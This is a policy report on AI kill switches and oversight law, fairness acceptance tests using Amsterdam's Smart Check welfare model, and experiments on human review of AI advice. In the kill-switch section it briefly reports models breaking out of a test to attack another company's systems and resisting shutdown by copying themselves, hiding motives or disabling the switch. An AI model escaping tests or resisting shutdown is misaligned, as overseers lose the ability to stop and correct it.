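| Korea's Framework Act on AI | A minister can order a company to end a violation, after an investigation | The service |
| China's measures on generative AI | Providers stop illegal content, and regulators can suspend the service | The service |
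| China's measures on human-like AI | Providers limit or stop the service after discovering a major security threat, and regulators can order a stop | The service |
| California's AI Transparency Act | A provider revokes the licence of a customer who has removed the ability to label AI content | That customer's use |

The figure of seven out of forty sounds worse than it is. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots that address much the same problem, and twelve are international documents, technical standards or corporate frameworks, most of which were never meant to be binding. Counting the chatbot laws as one and excluding those twelve gives seven out of sixteen. Perez also leaves out laws on activities that existed before AI, such as driving, so the count omits Texas's power under its transport code to suspend the authorisation of an unsafe automated vehicle.

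None of the binding provisions fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve, or when the system may restart. Under the older Korean act, a company that receives a shutdown request must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the government can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, so a company without one might argue that it has good cause to refuse.

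### Stopping and monitoring under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment or built into certain regulated products. The hospital tool from the first section, which flags patients at risk of deterioration, would probably count as high-risk if a European hospital used it. Three articles divide the duties between the provider (here, the company that sells the tool) and the deployer (the hospital).

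Article 14 covers human oversight. The provider must design the tool so that the people overseeing it can intervene in its operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The system must then halt in a safe state. For a car, that might mean parking off the road. For the hospital tool, a blank screen would be unsafe if nurses took it to mean that no patient was at risk, so the screen would at least have to show that the tool was off. The article leaves such details to the provider.

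Article 26(5) requires the hospital, as deployer, to monitor the tool in line with the provider's instructions. If the hospital has reason to believe that using the tool as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use, which article 14 only makes possible, and inform the provider and the authorities.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the tool's performance throughout its lifetime, some of it from hospitals, and to use the data to check that the tool still complies with the Act. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring continuous validation. But the article sets no minimum level of performance itself, so if the tool began to miss more patients on one ward, whether anyone had to act would depend on the Act's other requirements and the provider's monitoring plan.

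Public authorities cannot switch off an AI system themselves. Perez explains that they act mainly on a product's presence on the market. They can order a provider to correct, withdraw or recall a non-compliant system, and a recall can include disabling systems already in use. However, the order can give the provider up to fifteen working days to comply. That may be soon enough for a badly documented recruitment tool, but stopping an agent that is deleting files requires someone on the spot with a working switch.

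The Act as adopted in 2024 applied most of the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026, but the start dates have since moved. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules, including articles 14 and 26, until no later than 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Amendments followed in 2026, so the current deadlines under the three articles are in the consolidated text of the Act.

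### The AI Kill Switch Act

The United States has no comparable federal law. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. The White House's September 2026 voluntary accord with AI companies recommends controls and audits but, according to Perez, contains nothing on halting a system.

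The main federal proposal is H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which two members of the House introduced on 23 July 2026. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The bill would require developers above certain thresholds of computing power and revenue to maintain the ability to stop a model from producing outputs, cut off access, suspend a particular pattern of use, or shut the system down.

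According to Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a system capable of catastrophic harm, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) adds that companies would have to report incidents. Unlike the EU's article 14, the bill would both require a kill switch and let the government order its use.

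Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement in AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists the bill as under deliberation, and it had not become law when Perez's article appeared on 4 October 2026. CNBC's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) reported that Lieu, one of the sponsors, argued in August that Congress needed to pass it that year. The bill will lapse if it is not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

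### Whether to make safeguards compulsory

The case for compulsory safeguards is that voluntary ones are uneven. Four agents in the index run autonomously with no documented stop, and some frameworks ship with approval turned off. A fixed rule would give every customer the same minimum safeguards, including customers who don't know what to ask for. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting seems insufficient and that structured requirements may be necessary. Their evidence most directly supports a modest requirement that makers state whether and how their agents can be stopped. It gives weaker support to requiring the stop itself, because agents with no documented stop may still have one.

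A legal process could also limit the government. On 12 June 2026, US officials used an export-control order to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and access returned in stages that ended on 1 July. Perez recounts that the company objected to the order but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a clear and fair statutory process. Officials were able to stop the deployment without a law written for that purpose, but the lack of one left the grounds for the stop and the conditions for ending it unclear.

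TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises a drawback of these switches, which is that businesses could lose a model they depend on if the government shut it down. The June withdrawal shows that such a loss is plausible. This is a good reason to keep alternative ways of doing critical work, and perhaps to require switches that can stop one use or one agent at a time. It is a weaker reason to oppose having a switch, since a company may need to shut down a faulty model whatever the law requires.

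A compulsory switch might also fail. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* warns that capable models can resist shutdown by copying themselves elsewhere, hiding their motives or disabling the switch, and reports that models have already attempted all three. A law that only requires a switch to exist could therefore create false confidence. Regular tests would help, although a successful test on a system that accepts shutdown is little evidence that the switch would stop one that resists.

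Even a simple and reliable switch needs somebody to use it. Perez describes how a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts railway station in February 2026 and his clothing caught in the steps. For more than twenty minutes, people passed him without pressing the stop button beside them, which was marked as the law required. He died ten days later. Perez's own incident data suggest that AI systems have the same problem, since nobody stopped the harmful system in about four cases out of five.

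The objection about friction applies mainly to compulsory approvals. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* reports that when a task involves dozens of actions, repeated approval requests become a nuisance and users sometimes tune them out. Approving actions without reading them provides very little oversight, even if each approval is recorded as human oversight. Anthropic's products let users set separate permissions for different actions, so an agent may read a calendar freely but must ask before sending an invitation. Claude Code can also present a whole plan for the user to edit and approve before work begins. A law that required approval for every action could discourage both designs.

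Anthropic sells agents and benefits when they run with fewer interruptions, and it gives no figures for how often users stop paying attention. Approving a plan in advance also has a weakness, because the agent may run into something the plan didn't cover. Still, repeated approvals plausibly do wear down users' attention, which makes a compulsory stop button easier to defend than compulsory approvals, since users can ignore the button until they need it. Lawmakers could therefore require a working stop button and a usable log for all autonomous agents, and reserve compulsory approval for a few actions that are hard to reverse, such as making large payments or deleting records.

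## Trials before release: ethical acceptance tests

To find out before release whether a system treats people fairly, somebody has to run it on realistic cases and compare its results with a standard. In an ethical acceptance test, the parties agree on the requirement and the pass mark beforehand. CSIRO's interviewees described no such tests. However, the city of Amsterdam ran something close to one on a model for detecting doubtful welfare applications, and the results twice changed what the city did.

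### From a principle to a recorded result

Suppose the hospital from the earlier example wants to know whether its deterioration tool is fair to patients who need an interpreter. These patients may report symptoms later, so nurses may measure their vital signs less often and give the tool less to work with. The hospital could get from the principle to a result like this:

| Step | In the hospital | Who should agree to it |
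|---|---|---|
| Principle | The tool should not discriminate unfairly | Hospital management |
| Verifiable requirement | The tool misses deteriorating patients about equally often in both groups | Management, the supplier, clinicians and patients |
| User story | A patient who speaks little English wants the tool to notice a deterioration as reliably as it would for anyone else | Patients from that group and the nurses who look after them |
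| Test case | One past patient's measurements up to a certain hour, and whether the patient then deteriorated | Clinicians who judge the record, and a reviewer from outside the development team |
| Pass mark | A gap of at most 5 percentage points in missed cases | Management, after consulting patients and before anyone sees results |
| Recorded result | 60 of 400 missed in one group, 84 of 400 in the other; fail | The tester, and a manager with the authority to block the release |

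Developers contribute to the requirement through the supplier, but they don't set the pass mark. Lu and colleagues concluded from CSIRO's interviews that when two principles conflicted, developers usually followed one and overrode the other. The researchers contrast this with a balanced trade-off in which stakeholders make the final decision on values and risk. *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), the City of Amsterdam's manual for testing models for bias, recommends a meeting of data scientists, decision makers and a representative sample of the people the model may affect. It also suggests showing them simulated results, because most people find a concrete gap easier to judge than a formula.

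The city concedes that there is no widely accepted method for setting the pass mark, so stakeholders have to settle it case by case. A pass mark borrowed from elsewhere can be badly unsuitable. Under the American "four-fifths rule", a selection process is suspect if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate for the most favoured group. The hospital's tool catches 79% of cases in one group and 85% in the other. The ratio between those rates is 93%, so the tool would pass comfortably despite the 6-point gap. The hospital should also fix the pass mark before testing the tool, because a team that has spent a year on it and sees a gap of 6 points will easily find reasons to set the limit at 7.

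The test cases need their own ethical check, since a biased set can let a biased tool pass. In old hospital records, a patient usually counts as deteriorating only if a nurse or doctor noticed. Suppose staff overlooked another 50 deteriorating patients who needed an interpreter, and the tool would have missed all of them. The records would show 84 misses among 400 patients, or 21%, but the true figure would be 134 among 450, or 30%. Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, describes a real case of this kind. An American algorithm for allocating extra care used patients' predicted costs as a stand-in for their needs. Because less money was spent on patients of colour, the algorithm gave them lower scores than equally sick white patients. A test that compared its predictions with actual costs would probably have found little wrong.

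Reviewers should also ask whether the cases include enough patients from small groups, and whether the hospital may use their records at all.

### A gap of six points

The tool misses 15% of the deteriorating patients in one group and 21% in the other. This 6-point gap exceeds the 5-point limit, so the tool fails. A test of reliability alone might have passed it, because it catches more than three quarters of the deteriorating patients in each group.

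Another 800 patients would have produced a somewhat different gap. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. For miss rates p₁ and p₂ in groups of n₁ and n₂ patients, the interval is approximately:

gap ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here that gives 6 ± 5.3 points, or about 0.7 to 11.3. The interval excludes zero, so there is probably a real gap between the groups. But the hospital had decided to tolerate a gap of up to 5 points, and the interval extends well to either side of 5. The data are compatible with a true gap of 1 point, a clear pass, and with one of 11 points, more than twice the limit. In a test of this size, a tool with a true gap of 4 points would fail more than a third of the time, and one with a true gap of 6 points would pass about as often.

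A larger sample narrows the interval, but slowly. With 4,000 patients in each group and the same percentages, the interval would be 4.3 to 7.7, which still includes 5. Getting the whole interval above 5 would take roughly 11,300 patients per group. A hospital with 50 deteriorating patients a month would need almost 38 years to reach that number, even if half of them needed an interpreter, so it would have to pool records with many other hospitals.

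The hospital therefore also has to decide beforehand how to treat a result whose interval includes 5. A strict rule would pass the tool only if the whole interval lay below 5. That is close to impossible with 400 patients per group. If the 144 misses had split evenly, 72 in each group, the interval would run from −5.3 to 5.3, and the tool would fail despite having no measured gap. A lenient rule would fail the tool only if the whole interval lay above 5, which would reward suppliers for testing on few patients. Judging by the estimate, with a minimum sample size, seems a sensible compromise. A failure then means that the hospital shouldn't release the tool yet, but it doesn't prove that the tool discriminates.

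Weerts points out that even a tiny difference can be statistically significant in a very large sample, and somebody still has to judge whether it matters in practice.

The supplier could also meet a limit on the gap by making the tool worse for the better-served group, so that it missed 21% of patients in both groups. The hospital should therefore limit the share of missed patients in each group as well.

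### Fairness measures that conflict

The hospital chose to compare missed cases. It might have reached a different verdict if it had compared how often the tool flags each group, or how often its flags are correct.

In a hypothetical example, 50 of 100 older patients and 20 of 100 younger patients deteriorate, so the groups' base rates are 50% and 20%. In both groups, the tool catches 80% of the patients who deteriorate and wrongly flags 20% of those who don't.

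| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorate | 50 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 40 | 16 |
| False alarms | 10 | 16 |
| All flags | 50 | 32 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 50% |

The tool has the same error rates for older and younger patients. But a flag on an older patient is right four times out of five, and a flag on a younger patient only half the time, so nurses may learn to ignore flags on younger patients. To make flags on younger patients right 80% of the time without missing more of those who deteriorate, the tool would have to cut its false alarms in that group from 16 to 4. It would then wrongly flag 5% of the younger patients who stay well and 20% of the older ones. To flag both groups equally often, the tool would have to flag 50 younger patients, of whom at most 20 deteriorate, so at least 30 of the flags would be false.

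The conflict follows from arithmetic. If a group has base rate p, and the tool catches a share r of those who deteriorate and wrongly flags a share f of those who don't, then:

share of flags that are correct = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

When r and f are the same for both groups but p differs, the result must also differ, unless the tool raises no false alarms or catches nobody. Better predictions can narrow the difference but rarely remove it. If the tool's false-alarm rate fell from 20% to 10% in both groups, the error rates would remain equal and the gap in the share of flags that are correct would shrink from 30 points to 22. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* therefore overstates the conflict when it argues that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another.

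Somebody therefore has to choose, based on what a flag does to people. The Amsterdam handbook uses a decision tree to separate models that help the people they flag from models that may harm them. The hospital tool's flags bring help, so the serious injustice is failing to flag someone who needs it, whereas a flag from a fraud model leads to an investigation, so the city would look at false alarms.

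Equal flagging is sometimes the wrong goal. Weerts gives the example of breast cancer, where an accurate model will flag far more women than men, and screening more women is justified. Weerts also describes an invented hiring algorithm that selects 60% of men and 33% of women. Among applicants with little work experience, it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, and among those with a lot, it selects 80% of both. Experience accounts for much of the gap, but whether an employer may rely on it is a legal and moral question.

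### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, in 2019. Caseworkers there review every application and pass doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit applicants at home. More than half of the investigations found no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an article by reporters from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The city wanted the model to take over the first screening, flag fewer people and be right more often.

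Amsterdam trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 characteristics such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It chose a type of model whose reasoning staff could follow. Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved the project. In March 2022, the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, told the city to stop. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), the city's own account, credits the council with valuable input on the design. The developers removed variables the council had objected to but carried on with the project.

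For the first trial, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators then re-examined the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. This was a good design, because the city could count false alarms without harming anyone. Lighthouse Reports later obtained the results by group and calculated four measures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch citizens | Non-Dutch citizens |
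|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags as a share of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model's results were worse for non-Dutch applicants on three of the four measures, and worse for Dutch applicants on the share of wrong flags. The figures imply base rates of about 47% and 60% for the two groups, so any realistic model would have produced a conflict between the measures. The base rates are doubtful because they come from the judgements of city staff, and the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation.

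The city chose to measure wrong flags as a share of all applicants, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That aim is reasonable, but the measure doesn't protect innocent applicants equally. With these base rates, if the model wrongly flagged 14% of all applicants in both groups, it would flag about 26% of innocent Dutch applicants and 35% of innocent non-Dutch ones.

By the city's measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Unusually, the city ran the same test on its caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

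The team knew that the project would end if it couldn't correct the bias, so it reweighted the training data, changing how much each past case counted. Among applications that had merited investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among applications that had not merited investigation. The gap in the chosen measure almost disappeared, but the gap in the share of wrong flags grew substantially. So did a gap that disadvantaged full-time parents, whom the city hadn't included in its bias analysis.

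The city took the result as permission to go ahead. Its entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it judges applications better than staff do. The entry now marks the model as out of use but still makes both claims.

### The live pilot and the decision to stop

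In the spring and summer of 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model, this time with real consequences. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

The sources partly disagree about how well the model did otherwise. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased, while the chance that one would uncover a problem barely changed. Openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model appeared to outperform the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The sources also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications in parallel. If caseworkers didn't, as Lighthouse Reports maintains, neither source had a sound comparison. The reversal of the bias is harder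 to explain than the extra investigations, which probably occurred because the model's threshold for flagging was too low. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population. The city could have raised the threshold.

Chance may have contributed. Suppose, for illustration, that the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and that the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, about 22% more women than men. The 95% confidence interval for the gap in error rates would be −0.8 to 5.3 percentage points, which includes zero. With twice as many errors in each group, the interval would just exclude zero. A pilot of this size could detect a large bias but could hardly rule out a moderate one.

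In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because, according to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city could not meet its own condition of preventing unintended discrimination "with certainty". The city council agreed in April 2024. No sample can provide certainty, so taken literally, neither a model nor the caseworkers could have met this condition. Stopping was still defensible, because the model had shown no clear gain in accuracy to justify a risk of discrimination.

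The people involved drew different lessons, according to the Pulitzer Center article. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year of testing. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said the city wouldn't use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, was uneasy that the city had simply returned to caseworkers whose own bias it had measured. Jiahao Chen, an outside consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than staff. Berkers and Chen have a strong point if the aim is to reduce harm, because cancelling the model left the existing harm in place.

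Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected to the project itself. Before the pilot, he warned that reweighting by nationality could leave bias against combinations of traits, such as being a migrant and a woman, and that the number of such combinations has no obvious limit. Afterwards he told reporters that the city had used every responsible-AI tool on "fundamentally a bad idea". The results partly support him, since the team fixed one gap and others appeared or grew. But caseworkers can also be biased against people with particular combinations of traits, and their bias is no easier to find.

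Smart Check is good evidence that a city can use acceptance tests and act on them. The first trial kept a biased model away from real applicants, and the pilot led the city to end the project, which had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It is much less clear whether the tests reduced harm overall. They probably spared some people a needless investigation prompted by the model, but nobody has shown that applicants fared better under the caseworkers.

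Other authorities tested far less. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports it had never run code to check whether its welfare-fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and the French social security agency CNAF confirmed it had never audited its model for bias. Practice may be improving: all 14 data professionals whom Weerts interviewed in the Dutch public and semi-public sector said they compare selection rates between groups and, where possible, error rates. However, these are self-reports, and they describe measuring differences, not agreeing on an acceptable limit. Altamirano, Vreeken and Ghebreab (2025) reviewed 35 Dutch machine-learning studies in public health and found pervasive gaps in how researchers identify, discuss and report bias.

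### Principles that resist testing

Acceptance tests suit reliability, fairness and parts of privacy because testers can count errors, gaps and leaks. For transparency, contestability and accountability, testers can mostly check only procedure. The hospital can check that the screen identifies the flag as AI-generated, that every complaint gets an answer within ten days and that a named manager is responsible for the tool. However, checking response times does not show whether the person who answered a complaint considered it.

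Human-centred values such as dignity are even harder to test. Wellbeing is too, because it depends on outcomes that mostly appear only after release, when monitoring has to replace testing.

Even for fairness, a test covers only part of the question. Under Dutch law, a practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is lawful if it has a legitimate aim and the means are suitable, proportionate and no more intrusive than necessary. A fairness measure can help to establish the disadvantage. It can't weigh the aim against the intrusion, which is why Weerts insists that such measures never replace a court's judgement. (Some laws do require bias audits, but an audit leaves this weighing to be done as well.)

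The Participation Council's main objection was that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing every applicant's personal data to find them was disproportionate. That objection would have applied even if the model had shown no gap between any two groups. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, similarly said that the question of what profiling is justified is political and can't be reduced to a checkbox. Elected representatives could have debated that question before development began, but in Amsterdam they learned about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start.

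## Controlled experiments: human override and explainable interfaces

After dropping Smart Check, Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers. Many organisations prefer to have the AI give advice and a person make the final decision, and managers expect that person to catch the AI's mistakes. Researchers have tested this expectation in controlled experiments, comparing people who decide with an AI's help with people who decide without it or with a different version of it. People usually do better with the help, but they miss many of the AI's mistakes and sometimes overrule it when it is right.

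### Four ways to intervene

| Form of intervention | In the hospital | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before a decision | The tool proposes paging the emergency team, and nothing happens until a nurse confirms | It delays every case, including the urgent ones |
| Override during a decision | The tool pages the team by itself, but a nurse can cancel the page or add a patient the tool missed | The nurse has to notice the mistake in time |
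| Reversal after a decision | Staff cancel a bed transfer that the tool ordered and restore the earlier booking | Nobody can restore lost time or undo an injury |
| Routing of uncertain cases | The tool handles clear cases and passes doubtful ones to a nurse | Nobody sees the cases in which the tool is confident and wrong |

Approval puts a human in the loop in the strict sense, and routing is a kind of human fallback. Each form works only if the person can tell good outputs from bad ones, and an explainable interface is supposed to help them do that.

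For a flagged patient, such an interface might show the reasons (a rising breathing rate and a falling blood pressure), the tool's confidence (a 70% chance of deterioration), and a limit, such as lower reliability for patients on dialysis. It might also show what would change the result, for instance that the flag would disappear if the breathing rate returned to normal. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. Tools that read images often show a heat map of the areas that most influenced the output, or similar images with the same diagnosis.

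Even a system that works well on average makes mistakes, and an explanation could help a nurse recognise them. Explanations may therefore remain useful, though one of CSIRO's interviewees saw them as a temporary need. Experiments can measure whether explanations help nurses recognise mistakes.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions and gets 5% of them wrong. A reviewer checks every decision and corrects 60% of the errors, but also overturns 3% of the correct decisions. The reviewer fixes 300 of the AI's 500 errors, leaving 200, and introduces 285 new ones by overturning some of the 9,500 correct decisions. That makes 485 errors, a rate of 4.85%, so the 10,000 reviews prevented a net 15 errors.

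If the AI's error rate is e, and the reviewer catches a share c of its errors and overturns a share o of its correct decisions, then:

final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)o

A one-point change in the overturn rate matters far more here than a one-point change in the catch rate, because there are 19 times as many correct decisions as errors. Raising the catch rate from 60% to 61% would prevent 5 errors per 10,000 decisions, while lowering the overturn rate from 3% to 2% would prevent 95. A reviewer who caught every error but overturned 3% of the correct decisions would still leave a final error rate of 2.85%.

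Review reduces the number of errors only if c/o is greater than (1 − e)/e, which is the AI's odds of being right. With an error rate of 5%, those odds are 19 to 1, and this reviewer's ratio of 60 to 3 is only just high enough. The same reviewer would be very useful with a poor AI and harmful with an excellent one:

| AI's error rate | Final error rate after review | Highest overturn rate at which review still helps |
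|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.4% | 15% |
| 5% | 4.85% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 0.6% |

This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If the 300 errors the reviewer removes are missed patients and the 285 new ones are false alarms, the review is well worth having. The calculation also assumes that a reviewer who spots an error knows the right answer, which is much less certain for a diagnosis than for a yes-or-no decision.

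Routing only low-confidence cases to a reviewer can do better with less work. Suppose the AI reports low confidence in 1,000 of the 10,000 cases, and these contain 300 of its 500 errors. A reviewer with the same rates who checks only these cases corrects 180 errors, misses 120 and adds 21. Together with the 200 errors among the confident cases, this gives a final error rate of 3.41%. The gain depends on errors being more common in the low-confidence cases. If those cases were no harder than the rest, they would contain about 50 errors, and the reviewer would correct about 30 and add 28 or 29, for almost no net gain. In practice, cases that are hard for the AI may also be hard for the reviewer, so the real gain is probably smaller than in this example.

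Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong, lowers the catch rate. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, raises the overturn rate. An experiment has to measure both rates to show whether review helps.

### Whether people improve on the AI

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. The meta-analysis put the results on a common scale using Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of individual results. People with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), but somewhat worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

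Combining people with AI produced better results than either alone when people were better at the task (g = 0.46), but worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one study that used AIs with the same accuracy, 73%, on different tasks. At detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the combination 69%. At classifying birds, people alone scored 81% and the combination 90%. People classifying birds corrected more of the AI's errors than they introduced by overturning its correct answers, while people judging hotel reviews introduced more errors than they corrected. A plausible reason, suggested in the meta-analysis, is that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

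Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average. That average covers very different studies, though, so a helpful explanation in one experiment can cancel out a misleading one in another.

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The meta-analysis therefore provides much evidence about override and very little about routing or reversal. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. Their combined result was positive (g = 0.22) but far too uncertain to rely on.

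Most of these experiments predate the use of large language models by doctors, but later trials have had similar results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored a median of 76%, against 74% for those with conventional resources, a difference that chance could easily explain. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the conventional group.

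*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two follow-ups. In a 2025 trial on managing patients' care, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer. In a 2026 trial, physicians did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion. Physicians working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

These results are good evidence that doctors benefit from AI advice on written cases, but not that a doctor's review makes a strong model more accurate. As models improve, reviewers need to be more selective about overriding them just to avoid doing harm.

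### Automation bias among doctors

Researchers study automation bias directly by planting errors in the AI's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians.

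Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received the flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The trial report presents this as the effect of automation bias, but the true effect is probably smaller, because the second group received wrong advice on three cases and also lacked the correct advice that the first group had on them. A third group with no AI would have made it possible to separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice.

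The same difficulty affects an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

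Studies that record a person's opinion before and after the AI's advice can better isolate the harm it does. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the tumour cell percentage in tissue samples was above or below 25%. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their answer to match the AI's. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a correct judgement in 38, about 7% of all assessments, so on this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good. Time pressure didn't change how often they abandoned a correct judgement, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

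*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a much lower figure. In a trial where pathologists read samples both with and without AI, adopting the AI's wrong advice harmed their readings in only 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 observations, so this harm occurred in a tenth of the cases where there was wrong advice to adopt. Much of the difference between 0.2% and the higher figures from other experiments therefore reflects how often the AI erred. A hospital that wants to know how well its staff resist bad advice should analyse the cases where the AI was wrong separately, even if there are few of them.

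### Explanations that persuade

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians predictions from deliberately biased models to test whether seeing the reasoning behind wrong advice would make them less likely to follow it. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* reports that diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3% as a result of the biased predictions. According to *AI Consilium*, visual explanations did not eliminate the harm, even though they could have shown clinicians that something was wrong.

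Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared several kinds of explanation. They asked 623 members of the public to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the AI was right about 10 of them. The participants' accuracy changed as follows:

| What people saw with the prediction | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
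|---|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| A heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| A written explanation from a language model | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

Written explanations were the most persuasive whether the AI was right or wrong, and people trusted them even when dermatologists had rated them low quality. They still produced the highest overall accuracy, because the AI was usually right. If the effects stayed constant, written explanations would beat a bare prediction whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. That is a decent argument for including them in a low-risk product. The argument is weaker for melanoma, because one missed cancer can outweigh several correctly identified moles, and most of the improvement in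 the experiment came from the moles.

Xu and colleagues gave a harder task to 153 primary care physicians, who had to name the skin disease in a photograph. Wrong advice barely affected their accuracy, but their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so they had few correct answers to lose. Xu and colleagues attribute the result to expertise, which may be part of the reason, since medical students deferred to the AI more on the same task. Physicians' accuracy rose by 17.7 percentage points when the AI gave written explanations and by 25.8 points when it gave only a prediction, although chance could explain the difference. The explanations did make physicians' confidence match their accuracy more closely.

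Source citations can mislead people in a similar way. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, and then again after seeing a language model's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. By the study's figures, the model alone was right on about 87% of the questions that three physicians had rated, so it probably outperformed the physicians even when they had its help.

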